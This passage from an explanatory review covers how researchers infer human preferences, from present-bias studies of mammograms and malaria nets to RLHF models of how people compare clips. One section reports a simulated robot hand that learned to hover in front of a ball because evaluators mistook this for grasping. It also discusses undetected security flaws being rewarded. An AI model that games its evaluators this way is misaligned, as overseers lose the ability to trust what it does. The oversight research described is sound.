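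Richard Thaler's example from 1981 shows how β produces a reversal. Many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Suppose β is 0.4 and ordinary discounting is negligible. One apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.8, so the person chooses one today. A year ahead, β applies to both options, which are worth 0.4 and 0.8, so the person prefers two. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) point out in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that a change in how much the person likes apples could explain the same choices, so they don't quite prove present bias.

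### Flu vaccinations in two towns

Choices alone can't separate discounting from the reward. Abbring and colleagues prove that for any β and δ, some set of rewards reproduces a sophisticated agent's behaviour exactly. Rawat and Rust found the same difficulty by counting unknowns. Economists deal with it by looking for an exclusion restriction, something that changes the future consequences of an action but not its immediate reward.

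Suppose that people in two towns can have a flu vaccination. The injection has an immediate cost c, and the protection is worth B later, which people multiply by a weight D because it lies in the future. The log odds of having the injection are then DB − c. Forecasters expect a mild outbreak in one town, where B is 2, and a severe one in the other, where B is 4. In the first town, half the people have the injection. Many combinations of c and D would explain this, but they predict different behaviour in the second town:

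| Cost of the injection (c) | Weight on the future (D) | Vaccinated, mild outbreak | Vaccinated, severe outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 55% |

If 73% of people in the second town have the injection, D must be 0.5 and c must be 1. The forecast would have had a larger effect on people who simply hated injections and a smaller effect on people who hardly cared about the future.

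The calculation works only if the immediate cost is the same in both towns. If people in the second town are frightened and the injection brings them immediate relief worth 0.5, the log odds there rise from 1 to 1.5, and the researcher wrongly estimates D at 0.75.

The researcher also needs to know B, and usually estimates it from what people do later. When the final period has two options and one has a reward of zero, the value of having the choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that people take the zero option. If they take it 27% of the time, that value is 1.31.

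For benefits one period away, D equals βδ, so the example doesn't distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience. To separate them, the researcher needs to know how people respond to consequences further ahead. The weight on benefits two periods away is βδ². If the two weights are 0.45 and 0.405, dividing the second by the first gives δ = 0.9, so β must be 0.5. An exponential discounter who gives a weight of 0.45 to the next period would give only 0.20 to the one after it.

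### Why women skip mammograms

In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2010) asked whether present bias helps explain why many American women go without breast cancer screening. They used the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews a national sample of older Americans every two years. Their data covered 7,021 women aged 51 to 64 with no cancer diagnosis, and 12,307 pairs of consecutive interviews between 1996 and 2008. About 76% of the women reported having a mammogram.

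In Fang and Wang's model, the immediate reward for having a mammogram depends only on a woman's health and household income. Having one may lower her risk of dying or being in bad health two years later. They used seven other facts as exclusion variables: her age, race, education, marital status and insurance, her mother's education, and whether her mother was alive or had lived past 70. For instance, a mother's long life helps predict her daughter's survival but shouldn't affect how uncomfortable a mammogram is.

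Fang and Wang also estimated β̃, the present-bias factor a woman expects to have in future. It equals β for a sophisticated woman and 1 for a completely naive one. The estimates were 0.72 for both β and δ, and 0.9999 for β̃. On these figures, the women gave a reward two years away 52% of the weight of an immediate one, but expected to have no present bias at their next decision. When Fang and Wang replaced the facts about mothers with the same facts about fathers, β was 0.75 and δ was 0.80.

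They then used the first set of estimates to predict what would have happened without these biases. If the women had foreseen their own present bias, 78% would have had mammograms. Without any present bias, 82% would have, including about a quarter of the women who actually skipped screening.

Some of the exclusion variables are doubtful. An insured woman probably pays less for a mammogram, so insurance changes the immediate cost as well as her later health.

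A bigger problem is Fang and Wang's assumption that women know how much a mammogram improves their chances of survival. They estimate the improvement by comparing women who had one with women who didn't. With the other variables held constant, women who had a mammogram had 41% lower odds of dying from any cause within two years. Screening can't account for most of that, because breast cancer causes only a fraction of all deaths, and Fang and Wang cite a 35% reduction in breast cancer deaths from screening among women over 50. Women who go for screening are probably healthier or more careful in other ways. In this model, a woman who correctly expects a small benefit could look like one who undervalues a large one.

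### The dispute over the proof

Fang and Wang claimed in the 2015 published version of their study that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost any data set generated by their model would determine all three discounting parameters. Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that their proof doesn't support this claim.

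Fang and Wang's argument starts by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Choice probabilities and exclusion restrictions both supply equations, and with enough restrictions there are more equations than unknowns. For almost all possible data sets, such equations have no solution. Fang and Wang reasoned that data generated by the model must have at least one solution, the true values, and concluded that there are no others.

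Abbring and Daljord object to the last step. The theorem behind the argument covers all but a negligible set of cases. If the theorem applies at all, every data set the model can generate falls in that set.

One of their counterexamples is equivalent to weighing two books together on three scales. This gives three equations in two unknowns, and three numbers chosen at random would almost certainly be inconsistent. Accurate scales will agree, but however many we use, we learn only the total weight of the books. Another of their examples also has more equations than unknowns, but its data do determine the answer, so we can't distinguish the two cases by counting equations.

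Abbring and Daljord therefore called the proposition "void" and its proof incorrect and incomplete. They did not show that the estimates for mammograms were wrong, or that such data could never determine the three parameters. They described the case of partly naive people as an open question. Their comment appeared in 2020 in the journal that had published the original study. Fang gave them feedback before it was published, but he and Wang don't appear to have published a reply.

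### Finding the product but not the factors

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov worked out what exclusion restrictions can achieve when people are sophisticated. The researcher can then estimate what people expect to do later from what they actually do, which doesn't work for naive people.

Abbring and colleagues show that a researcher needs at least two exclusion restrictions, because there are two unknowns, β and δ, and that the resulting equations must not duplicate each other. If the decision problem has a fixed end, the researcher also needs at least three periods of choices. Under these conditions, only a limited number of pairs of β and δ can fit the data, and each pair comes with its own rewards. In a ten-period problem with restrictions in the first two periods, for example, at most 72 pairs fit. Further restrictions can rule out more pairs, and in their three-period example only one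 pair fits. They think Fang and Wang's model may also be identifiable, despite the faulty proof.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, also proves that β, δ and the rewards of sophisticated agents can be determined from changes in choice probabilities over time. This still requires limits on how the rewards change, because rewards that varied freely from one period to the next could reproduce the same choices under any discounting.

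These proofs assume unlimited data. To test finite data, Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices in three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. Their estimates of the product βδ were close to the true value of 0.4. The separate estimates of β and δ were much less precise and spread along a curve where βδ stays near 0.4. β and δ appear mostly as a product in the equations, and only one term distinguishes them.

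Correcting present bias requires knowing β and δ separately, not just their product. A person with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 is impatient even about choices between two future dates. A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 has the same product but is fairly patient about the future and strongly biased towards the present. Removing only the present bias would make a reward one period away worth 0.5 times its immediate value to the first person and 0.8 times to the second. The data determine how much people discount the next period, but not how much of that discounting is bias.

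Abbring and colleagues report similar trouble with American households' purchases of margarine. Their exclusion restriction was the price of rival brands, which doesn't change the reward from buying a given brand today but can affect the value of becoming loyal to it. An earlier analysis of the same data assumed exponential discounting and estimated δ at 0.41 per week. At that rate, a reward four weeks away would be worth less than 3% of an immediate one, so the estimate probably reflects more than patience. Shoppers may not think about future margarine prices. The 2025 version of the paper omits the new estimates because Daljord, who had calculated them, died in 2020 and his co-authors can no longer access the data.

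### Mosquito nets in Odisha

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals more directly, for example by studying people who choose to restrict their own later options. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, offered people such a choice and also asked about their beliefs and time preferences.

They studied households in rural Odisha, an Indian state where malaria is endemic. Insecticide-treated nets protect against malaria but need regular re-treatment. The households expected malaria to be costly and strongly believed that the nets worked. Even so, nearly half didn't buy nets when they could pay with a small loan.

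Mahajan and colleagues used people's stated beliefs about the future as an exclusion variable. If two households differ only in how much malaria they expect, the cost and nuisance of a net are the same for both, but the expected benefit differs. The effect of the belief on purchases therefore shows how much weight households give to the future. Unlike Fang and Wang's method, this one doesn't require people's beliefs to be accurate, but people must report them correctly. The belief also mustn't change the immediate reward, which it would if a net helped a worried family sleep better on the first night.

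Mahajan and colleagues assumed that the population contained time-consistent, naive and sophisticated households, and treated answers to the questions about time preferences as imperfect signs of a household's type. Groups that give different answers contain different mixtures of types, so comparing the groups' purchases helps to show how each type behaves. This works only if the answers are unrelated to purchases among households of the same type.

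Mahajan and colleagues estimated that about a third of the households were time-consistent, half were naive and a sixth were sophisticated. Their preferred estimates of β were 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. Ignoring ordinary discounting, this means a naive household today values protection worth 1,000 rupees in future at only 60 rupees. For naive households, the most general version of the method gives a range for the discounting parameters, and a single figure requires further assumptions. They calculated that present bias added malaria costs of about four times the price of a net for the median household.

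Households also had a choice of contracts. Under the standard contract, they bought a net and could pay for re-treatment later. The commitment contract included two re-treatments from the start, which should appeal to people who know they will otherwise put them off. Economists often take demand for such contracts as evidence of sophistication, but here the naive households were more likely to choose the commitment contract. They may have fully expected to re-treat their nets and seen no drawback in paying early. A researcher who classified households by their choice of contract would therefore have misclassified many of them.

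A β of 0.06 is so low that it may include other reasons for not buying, such as a shortage of cash. In a related trial in the same state, Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues (2014) found in *Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria* that 52% of households bought nets when they could get a loan, and concluded that a lack of cash had helped keep earlier sales low. A family that is in debt all year may turn down a net and also tell an interviewer that it would rather have money now than more money later. Unless the model accounts for the debt, the family will look present-biased. The debt will also affect both its survey answers and its purchases, while the method assumes that only the family's type affects both.

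### Real biases, assumed models

Unlike the grid simulations, field data reflect biases that no researcher programmed. They can show how common a bias is, how much it varies between people and how much it harms them. But the true reward and β are unknown, so researchers can't check their estimates against them.

Published estimates of β vary widely. Fang and Wang estimate it at 0.72 for mammograms and cite an earlier estimate of 0.34 for American single mothers deciding whether to work or claim welfare. The estimates for nets are even lower. People may be more biased in some decisions than in others, or the estimates may reflect different factors that the studies' models omit.

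Part of the difference could come from the length of a period. Beta-delta discounting separates the present from everything later, and the researcher chooses where the present ends. A period lasted two years in the mammogram study and one year in the welfare study. Both models therefore treat a reward six months away as immediate, although the discomfort of a mammogram is over in minutes. None of these studies estimated the form of discounting itself.

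All these models also assume that shocks are drawn afresh in each period from a known distribution. If a woman skips one mammogram after another because she has been afraid of hospitals since childhood, the model treats her fear as a new, independent shock each time. For a similar reason, the Boltzmann model failed to predict the cooks who kept taking the longer route. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out unobserved shocks lasting several periods, and they reduce the problem by letting preferences differ between types and over time. The choice of distribution can also affect the estimates. Fang and Wang note that Paserman's 2008 estimates of present bias among unemployed people were sensitive to the assumed distribution of wage offers.

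Predicting what people would do without the bias requires one more assumption. Skalse and Abate proved that rewards which fit a biased person's behaviour equally well can imply different choices once the bias is gone. Fang and Wang could still give a single figure, 82%, partly because they had fixed some rewards in advance. They set the reward for going without a mammogram to zero in every state, and the reward for being dead to zero as well. Taken literally, this means that, shocks aside, a woman who skips screening gets the same reward over those two years as she would if she were dead. Abbring and colleagues point out that a baseline of this kind can't be tested against people's choices, although changing it would alter many of the model's predictions.

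## Human models trained on large sets of choices and comparisons

The economists who model present bias estimate only a few numbers from data and fix the rest of the model in advance. With far more data, researchers might be able to fix less. Psychologists have tried this with thousands of gambles and millions of choices from experiments. AI developers instead collect people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour, and they also need a model of how people make those judgements.

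### Ten thousand gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. Each problem offered two gambles with different payoffs and probabilities. At the end, the researchers picked one of each participant's choices at random and paid the participant according to it.

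They then trained a series of neural networks on about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest. Each network had a structure that expressed a psychological assumption. The most restricted one followed expected utility theory:

P(A) ∝ exp(β Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ)

P(A) is the probability of choosing gamble A, xᵢ and pᵢ are its payoffs and their probabilities, and β is the rationality coefficient. Economists normally write down the utility function u themselves, but here a network learned it. The learned function looked much like theirs, flattening out as payoffs grew and treating losses differently from gains, but it predicted choices better than any of theirs.

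The next network also learned how people weigh probabilities, as in prospect theory. It gave too much weight to low and medium probabilities, though the distortion was much smaller than most studies find. A third network could combine the payoffs and probabilities of a gamble in any way, which was a bigger improvement than the step from expected utility to prospect theory. The last network evaluated both gambles together, so that the value of one could depend on the other, and this produced the largest improvement.

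| Model | What the data determine | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each payoff | 81.4 |
| Prospect theory | Also the weight of each probability | 82.3 |
| Unrestricted network | Everything about how people compare two gambles | 84.8 |
| Mixture of theories | Which of two value curves and two probability curves applies | 84.2 |

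The less constrained networks needed more data. When the data covered only as many problems as earlier studies had used, theories written by people tended to predict better than the networks did. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simple.

An unrestricted network explains very little, so the researchers tested which of its freedoms improved predictions. Letting the value of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble hardly helped, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot. They also examined the problems on which the simpler theories did worst. Some of these involved a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty. In others, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other.

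The resulting theory is the mixture in the last row. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two ways of weighing probabilities, one accurate and one that exaggerates small chances. Two networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each to use. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people pick the worse one.

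That fixed probability is the part of the model we can most confidently call a mistake, since hardly anyone wants less money. The rest is harder to divide into wants and errors. Suppose someone can accept or refuse a coin toss that wins $10 or loses $8. Under a symmetric utility function that counts dollars, the toss is worth $1 on average and they accept. If losses count double, it is worth −$3 and they refuse. In the mixture model, the same person moves between these two utility functions depending on the other options. We could treat the first function as what the person wants and the second as a bias, or the reverse, and the model would make the same predictions. Peterson and colleagues say that turning their descriptive theory into a normative one, about how people ought to choose, would also take human ingenuity.

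The researchers chose to use a mixture of curves, the number of curves and the Boltzmann form, and the data determined the shape of each curve and when it applies. They mostly fitted the model to pooled choices from many people, but after some adjustment it also worked for individuals, with an average squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

### When the payoffs are part of the question

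Choosing between gambles with stated dollar payoffs is a known-reward task. The network receives the payoffs as input and learns how people respond to them, so it doesn't have to infer what they want.

A model trained on gambles could still help estimate the value of a prize that has no price. Suppose a person chooses a 20% chance of a weekend in Paris about as often as a sure $20. If they weigh chances accurately, the weekend is worth $100 to them. If they treat 20% as though it were 26%, it is worth about $77. The model could supply the 26%, and the researcher would then solve for the weekend's value. Shah and colleagues used known rewards this way in their simulations. The method works only if people weigh a chance of a holiday in the same way as a chance of money, and Peterson and colleagues didn't test whether their model carries over to prizes without a price.

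Larger studies of strategy have the same difficulty separating what people want from how well they reason. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 two-player games, each defined by a table of payoffs. A deep neural network again predicted the choices better than the leading theories. But a player may care about the other player's payoff as well as their own, so someone who gives up money out of generosity could look like someone who can't think strategically.

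Predicting actions well is also generally weak evidence that a model has learned the reward. With the simulated demonstrators, the model that best predicted their actions recovered almost none of the reward. Stated payoffs prevent this failure during training because the researcher has already fixed what the numbers mean, but it can return when someone applies the model to behaviour whose payoffs nobody has stated.

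### A language model trained on psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into ordinary text. The experiments included 60,092 participants, who made 10,681,650 choices, and covered memory, learning and planning as well as decisions under risk, among other subjects. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They left the original model unchanged and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

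The resulting model, Centaur, takes the instructions and what a participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next response. It has no explicit utility function or discount rate. Binz and colleagues scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a probability of one half scores 0.69.

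| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that assigned a probability of 64% to each response people actually gave would score 0.44. Centaur, a single model, beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

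The tests of generalisation are less demanding than they sound. In the second row, magic carpets replaced spaceships, but the training data already contained the same task with spaceships. In the third, people chose repeatedly between three options with uncertain payoffs. The training data contained no such task with exactly three options, but it included some with two and some with more. Logical reasoning was absent from the training data, and Centaur fitted people's answers poorly. The questions came from an admission test for American law schools, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept all five, a model that gave each answer a 20% chance would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

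These scores also come from predicting one response at a time, given the participant's earlier responses. A model can do well at this partly by relying on people's tendency to repeat themselves. Binz and colleagues therefore ran Centaur on its own in three tasks, feeding its choices back in as though a participant had made them. In one, people can take whichever of two options has paid better or try the one they know less about. Centaur explored about as much as people did. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) agreed that Centaur predicts human choices well, but found that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's.

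Researchers also disagree about what Centaur's predictions show. Binz and colleagues present the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's does, although they trained Centaur only on behaviour. This is some evidence that the training made Centaur's internal activity more like people's, but it doesn't show which part of that activity, if any, represents what a person wants.

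For inferring what people want, the dispute matters less than Centaur's lack of a separate reward and planner. The researchers learned nearly all of this human model from data, but they learned it as a whole. A researcher could change the payoffs in the instructions and search for those that make Centaur predict what a person did. That would again assume that people respond to unstated wants, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, as they respond to the points listed in an experiment's instructions.

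### Language models that expect people to be rational

Ordinary language models are trained on a great deal of text about human weakness, so they might already contain a usable model of it. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They asked several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, to predict or simulate people's choices, and compared the answers with a large set of human decisions. The models' answers followed expected value, the average payoff, more closely than people's choices did.

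They also asked the models to infer what someone wanted from their choices, and the answers correlated strongly with the inferences people make. People, too, tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their actions. A system can therefore agree with human judges about what a choice reveals and still be wrong about how people choose. This weakens the case for treating human judges as a gold standard, as Evans and colleagues did with their drawings of walks to restaurants.

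All these models date from 2024, so the finding may not hold for the ones in use in 2026. Centaur shows that training on human choices can make a language model match real behaviour more closely. But a developer who uses an off-the-shelf model to interpret people shouldn't assume that training on text about biases has taught it to allow for them.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

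In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person often sees two short pieces of behaviour and says which is better. The usual model applies the Boltzmann formula to the total reward within each piece:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R₁ − R₂]))

R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by something other than these sums. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum because it contains no damage, but most people would prefer the second.

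Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour, which they call regret:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

V*(s) is the expected total reward from acting optimally from state s onwards. Q*(s,a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. The sum is over the steps in the clip. People tend to prefer the clip with the lower regret.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret. The second leaves the agent seven steps from the goal, so the total reward for the trip will be −9 instead of −5, a regret of 4. With regret in place of summed reward, the same Boltzmann formula predicts that 98%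 of people will prefer the first clip.

The choice of model also affects what comparisons can reveal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, changing it from −1 to 1, both two-step clips gain 4, so the usual model predicts the same preferences as before. But an agent that receives 1 per step should never go to the goal, because the rewards would stop there. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't show whether the agent should go to the goal or keep wandering. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret do identify which behaviour is optimal, because the highest-ranked clips have no regret and so show the best actions in every state. The proof requires unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, and a judge who, for each pair, prefers the clip with lower regret more often than not.

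Risk causes a similar difficulty. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A judge who compares outcomes by their total reward and makes no random errors ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last in both cases, so whether the gamble is worth taking can't be determined from the judge's answers.

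### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van drives around a grid to a destination. Arriving earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step on an ordinary road cost $1. The grid also had coins, roadblocks and more expensive roads. Each person practised driving and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped participants who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

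Regret predicted the answers better, with an average score of 0.57 on the measure used for Centaur, where lower is better, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position. Neither model predicts individual answers well, since even a score of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57%.

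The researchers then inferred the reward from the comparisons and gave it to an optimal planner. With about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected an extra batch of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model, which led to driving worse than random without that batch.

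Knox and colleagues' experiment is one of the few that recovered a reward from real people's judgements and could check it, because the researchers had taught everyone the true reward. But they chose between two main formulas for the human judge instead of learning one from the data. The regret formula also assumes that judges can recognise good behaviour. The researchers made the game hard enough that participants often couldn't work out the best route, and they note that the assumption will hold less well where people have less expertise. Someone who misjudges gravity in a lunar lander game would presumably also misjudge clips of other people's landings.

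*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then mistakes each action's negative regret for its reward. In the example with the goal five steps away, the inferred reward is 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, although every step really costs 1. An agent with this reward still does well on the original map. But if a gate opens behind the starting point and makes the trip shorter, the inferred reward for stepping towards the gate is still −2, which is the same error as in the toll bridge example.

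### Judges who misread what they saw

Both formulas assume that the evaluator knows what happened in the clip. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only hovering in front of the ball. They rewarded the wrong behaviour, and the robot learned it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes giving the algorithm a model of what the evaluator believes, so that it attributes the approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

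They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The evaluator attaches a value R to each feature. The true value of a piece of behaviour and the evaluator's rating of it are then

true value = Σ (amount of each feature present) × R

rating = Σ (amount the evaluator believes is present) × R

An algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs can solve the second equation for R and substitute the result into the first. Suppose an evaluator rates a working program at 2 and a working program with an obvious security flaw at −3, so the flaw must be worth −5 to her. She then rates a third program at 2 because she misses its flaw. An algorithm that accounts for the missed flaw can infer that the program is worth −3 to her, while one that treats her rating as accurate learns that some flawed programs are good.

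The correction fails if the evaluator never notices a security flaw. Her ratings then don't depend on how she feels about flaws, so they are consistent with any value for a flaw, including a positive one that would encourage a system to write vulnerable code. Lang and Forré work out exactly which values remain possible for a given set of beliefs. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different examples, taken together, span every combination of features that can occur. She can miss a flaw in one program as long as she sees flaws in others.

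All of this assumes that somebody already knows the evaluator's beliefs and the features she cares about. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial belief model always fits. Its only feature is "goodness", and it specifies how much goodness each piece of behaviour has and how much the evaluator thinks it has. But anyone who could write down that model would already know how good each piece of behaviour is. They prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own.

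Lang and Forré suggest building the broader model from an AI model's internal representations. One copy of the AI model would process what really happened, and a second would process what the evaluator saw. The second copy would either be prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or be an earlier, less capable version with similar blind spots. The algorithm would learn R from the second copy and the evaluator's ratings, then apply it to the first copy. Lang and Forré call the second copy the most speculative part of the proposal. They cite Centaur's match with brain activity as a sign that training on human behaviour can affect a model's internal representations as well as its answers. The results of Liu and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a model asked to think like a person may imagine a person who notices too much. The paper assumes a human model in its theorems and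 proposes this way to build one, but doesn't test it.

### Training people to fit the formula

Researchers can also keep the formula and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of steering people's answers in the delivery van game. In most of the experiments, the target formula was either summed reward or regret. They tested a third formula separately, in a version of the game with random events. It rates a clip by its rewards plus any change in the van's prospects.

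First, they displayed each clip's sum or regret on the screen while people compared the clips. Each group had about 40 people, and nobody told them to use the numbers. Their answers followed the displayed quantity more closely than a control group's did, and the rewards inferred from their answers led to near-optimal driving more often for most sizes of training set. This confirms that people respond to what they see, but the method isn't usable in practice because the display requires the reward that the researcher wants to learn.

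Next, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves, with worked examples and feedback. Each group had ten people, who then compared 50 pairs of clips. Both kinds of training brought people's answers significantly closer to the formula they were taught, but only the training in regret improved the rewards inferred from those answers. People trained to use sums followed their formula faithfully, but the rewards inferred from their answers did comparatively poorly. The proofs by Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be because sums contain less information about the best behaviour.

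The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to another game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth under different rules and rewards. People trained to use sums kept using them. An algorithm can learn more from choices based on regret, but the choices of people trained to use regret matched that formula no better than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that these participants were tired, because regret is harder to calculate and they reported more trouble concentrating and following the method.

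The third method changed only the wording of the question. It had significant effects only for some formulas in some settings.

In these experiments the researchers chose the human model, then got people to resemble it. That can be sensible, because answers that follow a known rule are easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can support this for the van, where everyone had learned the same point values beforehand. But someone comparing two care plans for an elderly parent has no list of point values to add up, and training them in a formula might change what they pay attention to as well as how they answer.

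## What a wrong model of the person costs

Nobody has a complete model of how people choose, and it is hard to train people to follow a formula outside a simple game, so an observer has to use a model that is somewhat wrong. A rough model may be good enough, and each improvement will help, if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But if a small error can ruin the inference, even a bias model learned from a lot of data may fail.

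### One bias at a time

To measure the damage, Chan and colleagues simulated people with one bias each. They started from the Bellman equation, which combines the two steps of value iteration:

V(s) = max Σ T(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Changing one part of the equation produces a planner with one bias:

| Part | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Use an average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
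| Transition probabilities | Raise each to a power and rescale | Illusion of control |
| Transition probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Reward | Use a logarithmic curve, with its own weight on losses | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future | Take the reward now or a blend of now and later, whichever is larger | Judging an experience by its best moment |
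| Discount factor | Reduce γ | Short-sightedness |
| Rounds of calculation | Stop after h rounds | Short-sightedness |
| Discounting rule | Divide the total by 1 + kV(s′) | Hyperbolic discounting |

The experiments tested inference in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three states each carried an unknown reward with four possible values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 actions and updated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. An observer who ignored the actions would give the true reward function a probability of 1/64. One who treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could give it an even lower probability.

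This can happen because a wrong model makes the observer confident. Suppose a near prize is worth 1 and a far one is worth either 1 or 4, with equal probability. A short-sighted person never notices the far prize, so they take the near one on each of three trips. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 calculates that the person would take the near prize 50% of the time if both were worth 1, but 4.7% of the time if the far one were worth 4. After three trips, the observer puts the chance that the far prize is worth 4 below 1 in 1,000. If it really is worth 4, the observer would have done better not to watch. An observer who knew about the short-sightedness would have stayed at 50%.

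The model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of an observer who confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, a reduced discount factor and a fixed number of steps.

### What an optimist gives away

Chan and colleagues found that for every bias except loss aversion, a correctly modelled person with that bias revealed more than a perfectly rational person did, at least at one strength of the bias, and that optimism did best. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

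In one of their grids, a person stands beside a hole, with one prize above and another below. Falling into the hole costs 10. One prize is worth 4 and the other 1, but the observer doesn't know which is which. Each move works 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time, so a step up or down carries a 10% chance of falling in, while a step away from the hole carries none. Suppose the square on the safe side is worth 3.8, because a longer route leads from there to the better prize. If the better prize is above, a rational person calculates

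up = 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 3.8 = 2.58

away = 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.54

and steps away. If the better prize is below, the person also steps away, so the observer learns nothing.

An optimist with ω = 3.16, the strength in Chan and colleagues' example, multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(3.16 × its value) and rescales. The optimist then sees almost no chance of falling in and a 94% chance of reaching the better prize. Stepping up looks worth 3.99 and stepping away 3.84, so the optimist steps up. The optimist would step down if the better prize were below, so the observer can tell from one step which prize is better.

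The observer can interpret the step correctly only by knowing that the person is optimistic. An observer who assumed the person was rational would have to infer a reward that justified the risk. If the safe square is always worth 95% of the better prize, a rational person steps up only when that prize is worth more than 31. This observer would identify the right prize but value it at nearly eight times its true worth or more.

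Chan and colleagues' proofs show the same dependence. In one, a person chooses between an action worth θ, which is always positive, and an action worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2, so how often they make mistakes reveals θ. But if β were 2, 88% would mean that θ is 1. Another proof uses an artificial planner that assigns a different policy to every reward function, so an observer who knows which policy goes with which reward function can identify the reward function exactly from the planner's behaviour.

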